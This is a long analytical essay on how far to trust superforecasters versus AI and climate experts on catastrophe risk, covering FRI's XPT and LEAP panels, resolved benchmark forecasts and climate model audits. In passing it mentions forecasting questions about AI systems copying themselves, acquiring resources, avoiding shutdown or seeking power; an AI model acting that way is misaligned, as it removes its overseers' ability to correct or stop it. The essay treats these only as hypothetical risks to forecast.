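FRI picked its sceptics after the XPT, from people who had stayed below 1%. This would have excluded anyone whom the discussions there had made much more worried. Suppose 100 superforecasters know nothing about AI risk at first, and a first round of discussion takes 30 of them above 1%. Researchers who then recruit only from the other 70 may find that a second round changes nothing, even though studying the arguments had already persuaded 30% of the original group.

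The real effect was probably smaller than this, because few people changed their minds in the XPT. But the 2023 study can't show how a superforecaster who has never thought about AI would react to the arguments.

Eleven people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. Given the median, average and highest final estimates, at least eight of the eleven sceptics must have ended at or below 1%. If two months of study left 80% of such people above 1%, a result like that would happen only about 0.02% of the time, but if it left half of them above 1%, it would happen about 11% of the time. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that nearly any forecaster who studied the arguments would become much more worried, but much weaker evidence against the idea that many would.

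The concerned group was just as unusual. FRI chose people it expected to put the chance of AI catastrophe above 10%, and many had careers focused on that risk. None of the three projects randomly assigned people to study the arguments, and none tracked a similar group that didn't study them.

### What would change their minds by 2030?

Perhaps the two groups agreed on how to interpret events but expected different ones. The participants and FRI's staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

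For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about catastrophe if it happened. The researchers illustrate a fairly useful crux with someone who now puts the risk at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the present estimate:

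0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

One of the best questions for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned participants would worry less if it did not, because several more years of progress would have passed without an ability they consider plausible. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

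Arithmetic explains part of this. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because their estimate should then already be above 0.1%. The gap is also measured in percentage points, so it nearly equals the concerned person's estimate. A sceptic who moved from 0.1% to 1% would raise their estimate tenfold but close only about 4% of a 22.7-point gap.

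The two groups also differed in which questions they found most informative. For the concerned participants, these were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems safe, while for the sceptics they were about new lethal technologies and AI systems being caught seeking power in harmful ways. Progress on many ordinary AI abilities and the effects of AI on the economy mattered less to both groups than one might expect from how often people discuss them.

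Studying the research on making AI safe might change a superforecaster's low estimate very little if that estimate depends on how hard it is to kill people or on how governments would respond. Good Judgment's superforecasters had already accepted that making AI safe would be hard. An AI specialist can therefore be mistaken to discount a forecast simply because the superforecaster hasn't studied that research.

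Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. The researchers think participants mainly saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, not as pressure to conform. Either way, some of these forecasts depend on what peers think, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

### A thousand years instead of 77

The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The outcomes were human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of AI with the wrong goals, and a fall in average self-rated well-being to below 4 out of 10.

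Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

The sceptics thought AI could be dangerous, but they mostly expected the danger to arrive later and to stop short of killing everyone. They gave a median probability of 1% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the concerned group gave 32%. That ratio of 32 to 1 is still large, but it is far below the ratio of about 167 to 1 for an existential catastrophe.

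Timing can't explain the whole difference, though. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, but their median forecast for an existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%. They must have thought that the early decades were safer than average, or that most of the bad outcomes would be much milder than extinction, or both.

Several sceptics didn't find their own low forecasts reassuring. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. The XPT's superforecasters likewise put AI first when FRI asked where an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers should go to reduce existential risks.

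### How far to trust a long argument

The researchers' last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of what happened to large animals when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for predicting the future.

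Someone who holds the sceptics' view could read and understand every argument about AI risk and still keep the same forecast, because they doubt that arguments of this kind can justify a high probability. Reading more of them won't settle whether they can.

The sceptics' doubt is a reasonable starting point. Long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong somewhere, and it counts against an argument if weeks of discussion fail to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. But the sceptics' argument that AI won't cause extinction also depends on several predictions, namely that people will notice problems, regulate AI and shut down dangerous systems.

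The concerned group may also have relied on theory because of the position they were defending, rather than a general preference for theory. Sceptics can point out that no technology has ever killed everyone, while people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it would happen. If the concerned group relies on theory only when discussing AI, a critic might suspect special pleading. But if they also do so on other subjects, it is a general habit, and researchers can test how well it works.

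Neither group has a clear lead in short-run accuracy so far. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a difference of only 0.18 standard deviations between the XPT's most and least accurate groups of participants. FRI's researchers have said they want to learn whether people who trust theoretical arguments are more or less accurate than people who don't, and whether the same split appears in debates unrelated to AI.

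## When a subject takes detailed knowledge to forecast

People who object to weighting forecasters by how well they know the arguments usually want to weight them by track record instead. A track record has the advantage that both sides can check it. But a good record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to accuracy on another, and some questions are hard to forecast without knowing the subject in detail.

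### Experts, dilettantes and simple rules

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which includes the scenario exercises, is mainly a study of accuracy. Over nearly two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. The experts were barely more accurate than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance, and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that the latest trend would continue.

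The experts were no more accurate in their own specialism than experts from other fields, whom Tetlock called dilettantes. But both groups did clearly better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so being well read helped on these questions.

The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project also spent more time on each question than others did, and they updated their forecasts often, usually by small amounts. Updating helps partly because a forecast made nearer the event can use later news. But a superforecaster's record also partly reflects how willing they were to keep studying a question. A superforecaster who spends twenty minutes on human extinction and never returns to it hasn't done the continued study that helped earn them the title.

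*Cause Exploration Prizes*, an essay about training experts to forecast, argues that people can quickly learn much of the specialist knowledge that many forecasting questions require, and that learning it well may be one of a generalist's skills. But it says most forecasters don't have enough time to do this, especially across several fields.

Once someone has made enough forecasts, their past accuracy predicts their future accuracy better than personality and reasoning tests do, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. *Crowd Prediction Systems* describes a process for finding the best forecasters this way, which takes thousands of people, hundreds of questions and several years.

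The skill it finds is real, but researchers have measured that skill over fairly short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is an impressive lead, but 300 days is only about 1% of the time between the XPT and 2100.

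Superforecasters' probabilities are also more precise than other people's. When researchers rounded them to the nearest ten percentage points, the superforecasters' Brier scores got significantly worse, which shows that they can tell a 63% chance from a 70% chance well enough to improve their scores. But the test doesn't show whether they can tell 0.38% from 3%, the two medians for extinction in the XPT, because both round to zero.

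### Do superforecasters beat experts?

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, traced a well-known claim about superforecasters and American intelligence analysts to a study that compared something else. According to the claim, the superforecasters beat the analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to secret information.

The 30% is how far the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method of combining forecasts beat a prediction market in which analysts traded on what would happen. The method gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better test results, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. It used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. The researchers chose it after comparing the results of many methods, although they said several others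 were nearly as accurate.

The project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when both groups used prediction markets. The simple average of the forecasters' predictions did notably worse. Much of the famous 30% advantage therefore came from how the project combined its forecasts, not from who made them. Good Judgment has since acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

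The study may not have tested expertise. A researcher who had written about the analysts' market pointed out, in reply to Leech and Yagudin, that analysts chose their own questions. So a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts. The best one found that forecasters and health professionals were about equally accurate. Only one, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better. A later review, Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, similarly concluded that the very best forecasters seem slightly better than experts, but that the evidence doesn't support a large advantage for forecasters in general.

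Leech and Yagudin suspected that detailed knowledge might matter more in machine learning, where a forecaster has to understand how a system's abilities change as it gets larger. They suggested recruiting machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, but gave only a 40% chance that this was right. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies they cited didn't include superforecasters, and said the best results come from using forecasters and experts together.

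Superforecasters may well be good at forecasting, but this undermines the idea that their record entitles them to overrule experts on every subject.

### The XPT questions that have resolved

The XPT allows a more direct comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate on these overall, but not on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities each group had given to four results that later happened.

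| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

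Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability.

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' 60 times.

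In both subjects, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. This helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore come partly from a habit of expecting rapid progress in whatever field they study, and partly from knowing more about it. Errors like these can partly cancel out, so equal accuracy overall can hide them.

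Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

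This result is awkward for both camps, because neither specialised knowledge nor a strong forecasting record made an individual more accurate than extending the past trend. But that method is no use for forecasting extinction, because humans have never gone extinct and so it would give a risk of zero however dangerous AI is.

Participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk; the correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant. But 38 questions give only a rough measure of someone's skill, which makes any real correlation look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.2, and 40% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected skill while the rest was luck. Researchers would then expect to find a correlation of 0.2 × √0.4, or about 0.13. With 169 people, they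 would need about 0.15 for statistical significance, so they would probably fail to detect the correlation.

More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, it would be another serious miss for the superforecasters. Otherwise, the two groups would score almost the same on this question.

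### FRI's newer panel

Since 2025, FRI has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and the public for forecasts about AI. The results suggest that professional knowledge doesn't reliably prevent people from underestimating AI.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

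The miss looks smaller because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together already solved three of them, although no single model had solved more than one. It is hard to learn much about a group's judgement from a question that depends on a few programming problems.

By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer seemed more conservative than experts about AI progress. The table gives median forecasts from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, except for the last row, which comes from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The time horizon is METR's measure of the longest software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the tasks take human experts.

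| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First year with an 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

METR partly answered the first question on 8 May, before the survey had closed, when it published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the medians of the other two groups.

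Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than experts. Nine months earlier, the panel had rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. This is some evidence that superforecasters, who are supposed to be good at updating, are good at it on AI too. But a group that starts with a lower rating has further to move when the news is surprising, so the larger change doesn't prove that superforecasters respond to evidence better.

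The panel's forecasts of AGI are harder to interpret. LEAP counts a system as AGI if it can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on most of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Participants forecast when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so their answers are partly about other panellists' future opinions. The median year, assuming it happens before 2100, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. FRI had to revise an early report on LEAP because it had misreported the answers to another question about panellists' future opinions, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

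### When experience produces good judgement

These mixed results make more sense if expertise depends on the question. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The subject must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback clear enough to learn those signs.

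The psychologist James Shanteau had reached a similar view in *Competence in Experts* (1992) by comparing professions. Chess masters, weather forecasters, astronomers and livestock judges performed well, while psychiatrists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The experts who performed well tended to deal with things rather than human behaviour, to face similar problems repeatedly and to find out whether they had been right.

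Chess meets both conditions very well. The rules never change, and a player who overlooks a threat usually finds out within minutes. A superforecaster who barely plays can't match a grandmaster at finding the best move, but could still do well at forecasting who will win, because chess ratings summarise the players' past results. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available game points. Using the formula doesn't require knowing the rules of chess. Whether a forecaster needs detailed knowledge therefore depends on the question, even within one subject.

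Weather forecasters also learn quickly, since they forecast rain every day and find out the next day whether they were right. They have good physical models and long records to check them against. Yet they can't say much about whether it will rain on a particular day three months from now, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they make the forecast unreliable. Their knowledge of the atmosphere no longer helps at that range.

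Flu returns every year, so epidemiologists can compare their forecasts with many past seasons. But at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, they faced a new virus with poor data and could not know how governments and the public would react.

For *How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2021), Gabriel Recchia and two colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 to predict four end-of-year figures about the pandemic. Each person gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. Well-calibrated people would have been right on three of the four figures on average, but the experts averaged 1.8. The experts also badly underestimated how large the pandemic would become. The public did worse, including the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test.

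So knowledge of epidemics, and whatever went with it, helped, but the experts were still much too sure of themselves. We also can't tell from the comparison how skilled forecasters would have done. The Institute for Progress review mentions a case in which internet users beat a combined forecast from epidemiologists during the pandemic. Someone with a strong forecasting record may do as well as an expert on such questions, even though an average member of the public does not.

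Geopolitics is even less regular. Coups and elections happen often enough to provide base rates, but each one depends on people who are trying to surprise each other. This may explain why Tetlock's specialists gained so little from their extra knowledge, and why careful generalists who follow the news can do well. Tournament organisers also choose questions that suit forecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that the questions have clear wording and definite answers, unlike many problems that governments face.

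Long-range AI risk meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Forecasters have no set of past cases in which a civilisation built AI systems more capable than itself, and they won't get feedback on a forecast for 2100 in time to improve. So neither AI researchers nor superforecasters can have trained their intuition on the question. If either group says that a catastrophe just feels likely or unlikely, that feeling deserves little weight.

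Forecasters can also reason from an explicit theory instead of intuition, and a good theory can let them predict something that has never happened. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion. Their guesses ran from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the winning guess, 18,000, was close to the truth. No base rate could have produced that number. But other leading physicists guessed far too low, even though they had equations and laboratory measurements to work from.

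AI specialists have measured how performance improves as developers use more computing power and data. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of what goals a very capable system would have, or of how governments would react if it misbehaved. Detailed knowledge should therefore help more with forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do than with forecasts of how much harm they will cause.

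### Knowing a field and knowing an argument

Some people counted as AI experts in a survey may lack the same engagement with detailed arguments that critics say superforecasters lack. A machine-learning engineer might count as an expert for knowing how to train a model on thousands of chips, without ever having read why an AI system might resist being switched off. A philosopher who knows that argument in detail does have this engagement, and might also count as an expert despite being unable to train even a small model.

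Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting signs of fraud. The same seems true of AI researchers. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses about its future, but cautions that their expertise is in AI research. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence".

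A rule that discounts forecasters for not knowing the arguments must therefore apply to these engineers too. It would be inconsistent to dismiss a superforecaster's estimate of 0.4% because they hadn't read enough, and then cite an AI researcher's estimate of 5% without asking whether that researcher had read any more.

The XPT's four AI results can't show which kind of knowledge helped the experts. Some may have been more accurate because they understood machine learning, and others because they had read arguments for AI catastrophe, many of which assume rapid progress. Larsen cites AI 2025, an open forecasting competition in which the people he recognised near the top all seemed to be specialists in AI risk. That would be evidence that engaging with the arguments helps, but he admits he was more likely to recognise such people and doesn't know whether any superforecasters took part.

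It would be a better test if researchers randomly assigned who studied the arguments and then scored everyone's forecasts on questions that resolve. AI systems may make such tests easier to run. The Hindustan Times article says companies that build AI forecasters give them only information from before a past event, ask for a forecast, then change the instructions and run the same question again. Researchers could do this with and without a briefing on the main arguments, over hundreds of past questions. They would have to make sure the system hadn't already learned the answers, or the arguments, in training. The results would apply directly to AI forecasters but only by analogy to people.

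### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Critics of superforecasters often argue that because superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, they are also underestimating the risk of catastrophe. The four benchmark results do count against the superforecasters' view of AI progress. Experts gave these results probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view.

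But the results are far from independent, because faster-than-expected progress in language models raised all four. If we treat them as a single surprise and take the geometric mean of the ratios, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.8 to 1. The right figure is probably between the two figures, and closer to the lower one.

Benchmark forecasts and catastrophe forecasts both depend on how quickly AI improves. A forecaster who expects slow progress will think dangerous systems are further away, and will give a lower estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A forecaster who underestimated progress should therefore raise their estimate of the risk.

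In May and June 2026, FRI asked LEAP's participants for the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and five times as high, 10%, if it was rapid.

Suppose that faster progress has the same effect on the XPT superforecasters' estimates, and that they originally gave rapid progress a 10% chance. Their median of 2.13% for a catastrophe of this size would then imply a risk of about 1.5% with slow progress and 7.6% with rapid progress. If they raised the chance of rapid progress to 50%, their overall estimate would become

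0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 7.6% = 4.6%.

That more than doubles their forecast, but still leaves it well below the AI experts' 12%. The 10% and 50% are invented, and the two studies involved different people, so the exact result doesn't matter much. But an error about the speed of progress can easily double a forecast of catastrophe without closing the gap between the groups.

The survey after the XPT also suggests this. The AI experts' median probability of extinction was still six times the superforecasters', even when participants assumed that AI would transform the world by 2070. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also reports that participants agreed much more about AI in the near term than about its risks.

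A catastrophe also requires AI systems to do harm that people fail to stop, and no mathematics test directly measures that. Specialists can disagree even about what a test of AI's research abilities implies for the speed of later progress. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes significant disagreement on this point, which led METR to survey eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters in a pilot with FRI. Even if AI did speed up research, several more steps would have to follow before it caused mass deaths.

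Critics can argue that the benchmark errors may come from a general expectation that the world will stay much as it is, which makes superforecasters underestimate both AI progress and the damage AI could do. This is plausible, since the sceptics in FRI's 2023 study did tend to assume that the world changes slowly. But the superforecasters' forecasts for carbon capture were far too high, so they don't underestimate every new technology. They also gave a higher probability than experts did on LEAP's question about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, which doesn't fit well with a general reluctance to imagine AI causing harm.

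Skill at one kind of question may also fail to carry over to another for reasons other than bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. But when FRI tested earlier AI systems on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, they did significantly worse. People's skills may not carry over perfectly either, and many questions about AI risk are conditional.

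Evidence on how accuracy declines with time doesn't settle the matter. The pseudonymous writer niplav studied forecasts from two public websites and found that people usually became more accurate as a given question neared its resolution. But questions that stayed open longer didn't seem to get worse forecasts, and the longest may even have got better ones. This may be because people ask easier questions about the distant future, such as whether a very unlikely event will happen. A later analysis, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found too many such complications to draw a confident conclusion.

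A listener might therefore apply only part of the benchmark evidence to forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose they start by weighting the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% equally, for an average of 7.1%. Applying the 2.8-to-1 evidence in full would lower the superforecasters' weight from 50% to 26% and raise the average to 9.4%. Applying only a third of it, measured on a log scale, would lower their weight to 41% and raise the average to 7.9%. A third is a guess, but it is easier to defend than ignoring the benchmark errors or treating them as if the superforecasters had already been wrong about a catastrophe.

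## Forecasts of climate catastrophe

Climate researchers also have to forecast both a change and the harm it will do. How far the planet warms depends mostly on physics and emissions, but whether the warming causes a catastrophe also depends on what farmers, governments and armies do. In both disputes, people have accused their opponents of not knowing the subject, but so far only the forecasts of warming are old enough to check.

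### Nordhaus's nineteen experts

In the early 1990s the economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts from economics, the other social sciences, technology and the natural sciences about the cost of global warming. He gave them three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. The scenarios fixed the amount of warming, so the experts could disagree only about its effects. One of his questions was about catastrophe, which he defined as a lasting loss of at least a quarter of the world's output.

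Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, called both the range of answers and the gap between disciplines "enormous". Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, fitted a curve to the average best guess of each group. For the natural scientists, the share of world output lost at a warming of T degrees was 0.0231 × T^1.57. For the mainstream economists, whom Nordhaus grouped with a few other social scientists, it was 0.0022 × T^1.87. The curves give these losses:

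| Group | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13% | 38% |
| Environmental economists | 7% | 13% |
| Mainstream economists and other social scientists | 2% | 6% |

At 6°C, the natural scientists' average best guess was already well past Nordhaus's threshold for a catastrophe. But at most three of them can have answered, because Nordhaus later left the three highest and three lowest estimates out of his own analysis, and according to Roughgarden and Schneider, this removed every natural scientist. One very pessimistic answer could therefore have raised their average a lot.

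Neither group had engaged with the whole question. The natural scientists knew more about what 6°C of warming would do to ice sheets, oceans and forests, while the economists knew more about how people cope when a crop fails or a resource runs short. An economist could fairly object that the scientists had ignored adaptation, and a scientist could just as fairly object that the economists did not know what people would have to adapt to.

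They also disagreed about which losses to count. People who expected heavy losses tended to attribute more of them to things the national accounts leave out, such as lost lives and species. Studying more physics or economics wouldn't settle how much a species is worth in dollars.

Nordhaus's decision to drop the extremes had large practical consequences. With his own estimate of the damage, his model of the climate and the economy produced a recommended carbon tax of about $5 a ton in 1995. Roughgarden and Schneider ran the model a thousand times with damage estimates drawn from everyone who had completed that part of the survey, and a quarter of the runs produced a tax of at least $50. They pooled the experts' estimates even though other researchers had warned against averaging groups who see a problem in fundamentally different ways.

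In *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2020), the economist Steve Keen complains that such surveys diluted scientists' warnings with economists' optimism. He also attacks economists for assuming that about 90% of output is safe from climate change because it happens indoors. That is a strong objection, since people who work indoors still need food, electricity and ports. But it doesn't justify ignoring economists on how societies adapt. In *Supporting Document to the DICE against pensions*, Keen argues that both scientists and economists should review papers on the subject.

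Economists who study climate have since given much gloomier answers. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals since 1994, and received 365 responses, according to Skeptical Science's *95% consensus of expert economists*. On average, respondents expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to cost about 10% of world output, and gave a more than 20% chance that it would cost at least a quarter.

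That 10% is much closer to the 13% from Nordhaus's natural scientists than to the 2% from his mainstream economists. Studying the climate may make economists more worried, but the difference could also have other causes. The later survey asked different people after two decades of extensive new research, and economists who were already worried may be more likely to write about climate change. The survey does show that someone can know the economics well and still expect severe damage.

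### The forecasting audit

The dispute over warming itself looks more like the one between AI specialists and superforecasters, because it was between forecasting researchers and climate scientists. In 2007 Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, audited the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They compared the report's account of climate models with a checklist of 140 forecasting principles, such as keeping methods simple and being conservative when uncertainty is high.

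Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, judged 127 of the principles relevant but lacked the information to rate 38 of them. Of the other 89, they thought the IPCC had violated 72, 60 of them clearly. They also looked through the chapter's 788 references and found none to research on forecasting methods.

Their argument resembles the case for giving track records more weight than subject knowledge. They cited Tetlock's finding that experts barely outperformed non-experts. They argued that climate models were only scientists' opinions in mathematical form, and that climate forecasters couldn't learn from their mistakes because the results took decades to arrive. They said that when so much is uncertain, the best forecast is that nothing will change. They didn't believe the climate would stay the same, but they said nobody had shown how to forecast it usefully.

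The audit's numbers make it look more objective than it was. Each author spent about an hour on the ratings after reading the chapter, using software that both had helped to develop. They invited other people to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time they published. They also claimed that a forecast of warming deserved no more belief than a forecast of cooling, but being unsure how much the planet will warm is no reason to think it is just as likely to cool.

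The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2007) replied on the blog RealClimate in *Green and Armstrong’s scientific forecast*. He thought that most of the 140 principles were common sense but that the auditors didn't know enough about climate models to apply them. They appeared to have read only one chapter of the IPCC's report and spoken to none of the world's roughly 20 modelling groups.

His best example was the principle that forecasters should test a model on data they didn't use to build it. Green and Armstrong thought climate modellers had failed to do this, and suggested withholding some past temperatures as a test. But the modellers start from physical laws, rather than fitting a curve to past temperatures, and adjust uncertain parts of the model mainly to match the present climate. They had then tested the models on the last ice age, and correctly forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption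 of Mount Pinatubo.

The auditors had also quoted a climatologist who asked why anyone should expect to predict the climate when the weather is so hard to predict. Schmidt explained that these are different problems. Weather forecasters calculate what today's atmosphere will do next, while climate scientists estimate how average conditions change when something, such as more carbon dioxide, alters the planet's energy balance. In January, a forecaster can't tell whether it will rain in London on 10 July but can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

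Some of Schmidt's other points were weaker. He mocked the journal that published the audit and the people its authors associated with, but neither has any bearing on whether the models work.

### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with those temperatures, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

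The researchers also compared each projection with the forecast that Green and Armstrong had recommended, using a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a no-change forecast).

A perfect projection has a skill score of 1, and one no better than assuming no change scores 0. The middle scenario that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988 is well known for overestimating the warming, by about 54%, but it still did much better than a no-change forecast. A no-change forecast misses all of the warming, so the scenario's skill is roughly 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. The published figure, which allows for uncertainty in the data, is 0.48. The average score was 0.69, and all 17 projections scored above zero.

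Part of Hansen's error came from overestimating future pollution, not from the physics. Radiative forcing is the effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the planet's energy balance. In Hansen's middle scenario, it grew 27% faster than it actually did. Since 1.54 ÷ 1.27 is about 1.21, he overestimated the warming per unit of forcing by only about 21%, which is within the margin of uncertainty. When Hausfather and colleagues adjusted all 17 projections in this way, 14 were consistent with observations.

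The adjustment is fair to the modellers, who can't be expected to know how much coal people will burn. But a government that wants to know how hot it will get also needs the emissions forecast to be right, so the unadjusted result of 10 out of 17 matters too.

A few of the early projections were accurate partly by luck. Some models from the 1970s ignored how long the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them warm too quickly, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them warm too slowly. The two errors roughly cancelled out. RealClimate (2019) nevertheless concluded that current models are probably right for mostly the right reasons, because both simple and complex models had done well. Schmidt helped carry out the test, so it wasn't independent of the dispute, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

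In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (2009), Green, Armstrong and the astrophysicist Willie Soon tested the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03°C of warming a year by applying it to the years from 1851 to 1975. The projection's errors were more than seven times as large as those of a no-change forecast.

But the IPCC had made that projection for a century of rapidly growing emissions. Between 1851 and 1975, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by only about 15%. Applying 0.03°C a year to that period implies about 3.7°C of warming by 1975, which no climate modeller would have predicted from such a small increase. Green and his co-authors treated the projection as a trend that should hold in any century, a mistake that anyone who understood where the number came from would have avoided.

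Forecasting researchers can do better than this when they study the models. *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011) compared statistical forecasts with those of a major British climate model. The statistical methods did well over a decade or two, and the comparison exposed weaknesses in the climate model. The researchers recommended combining the two approaches, which seems sensible because a statistical trend can work well for 20 years but can't show what would happen if the world stopped burning coal.

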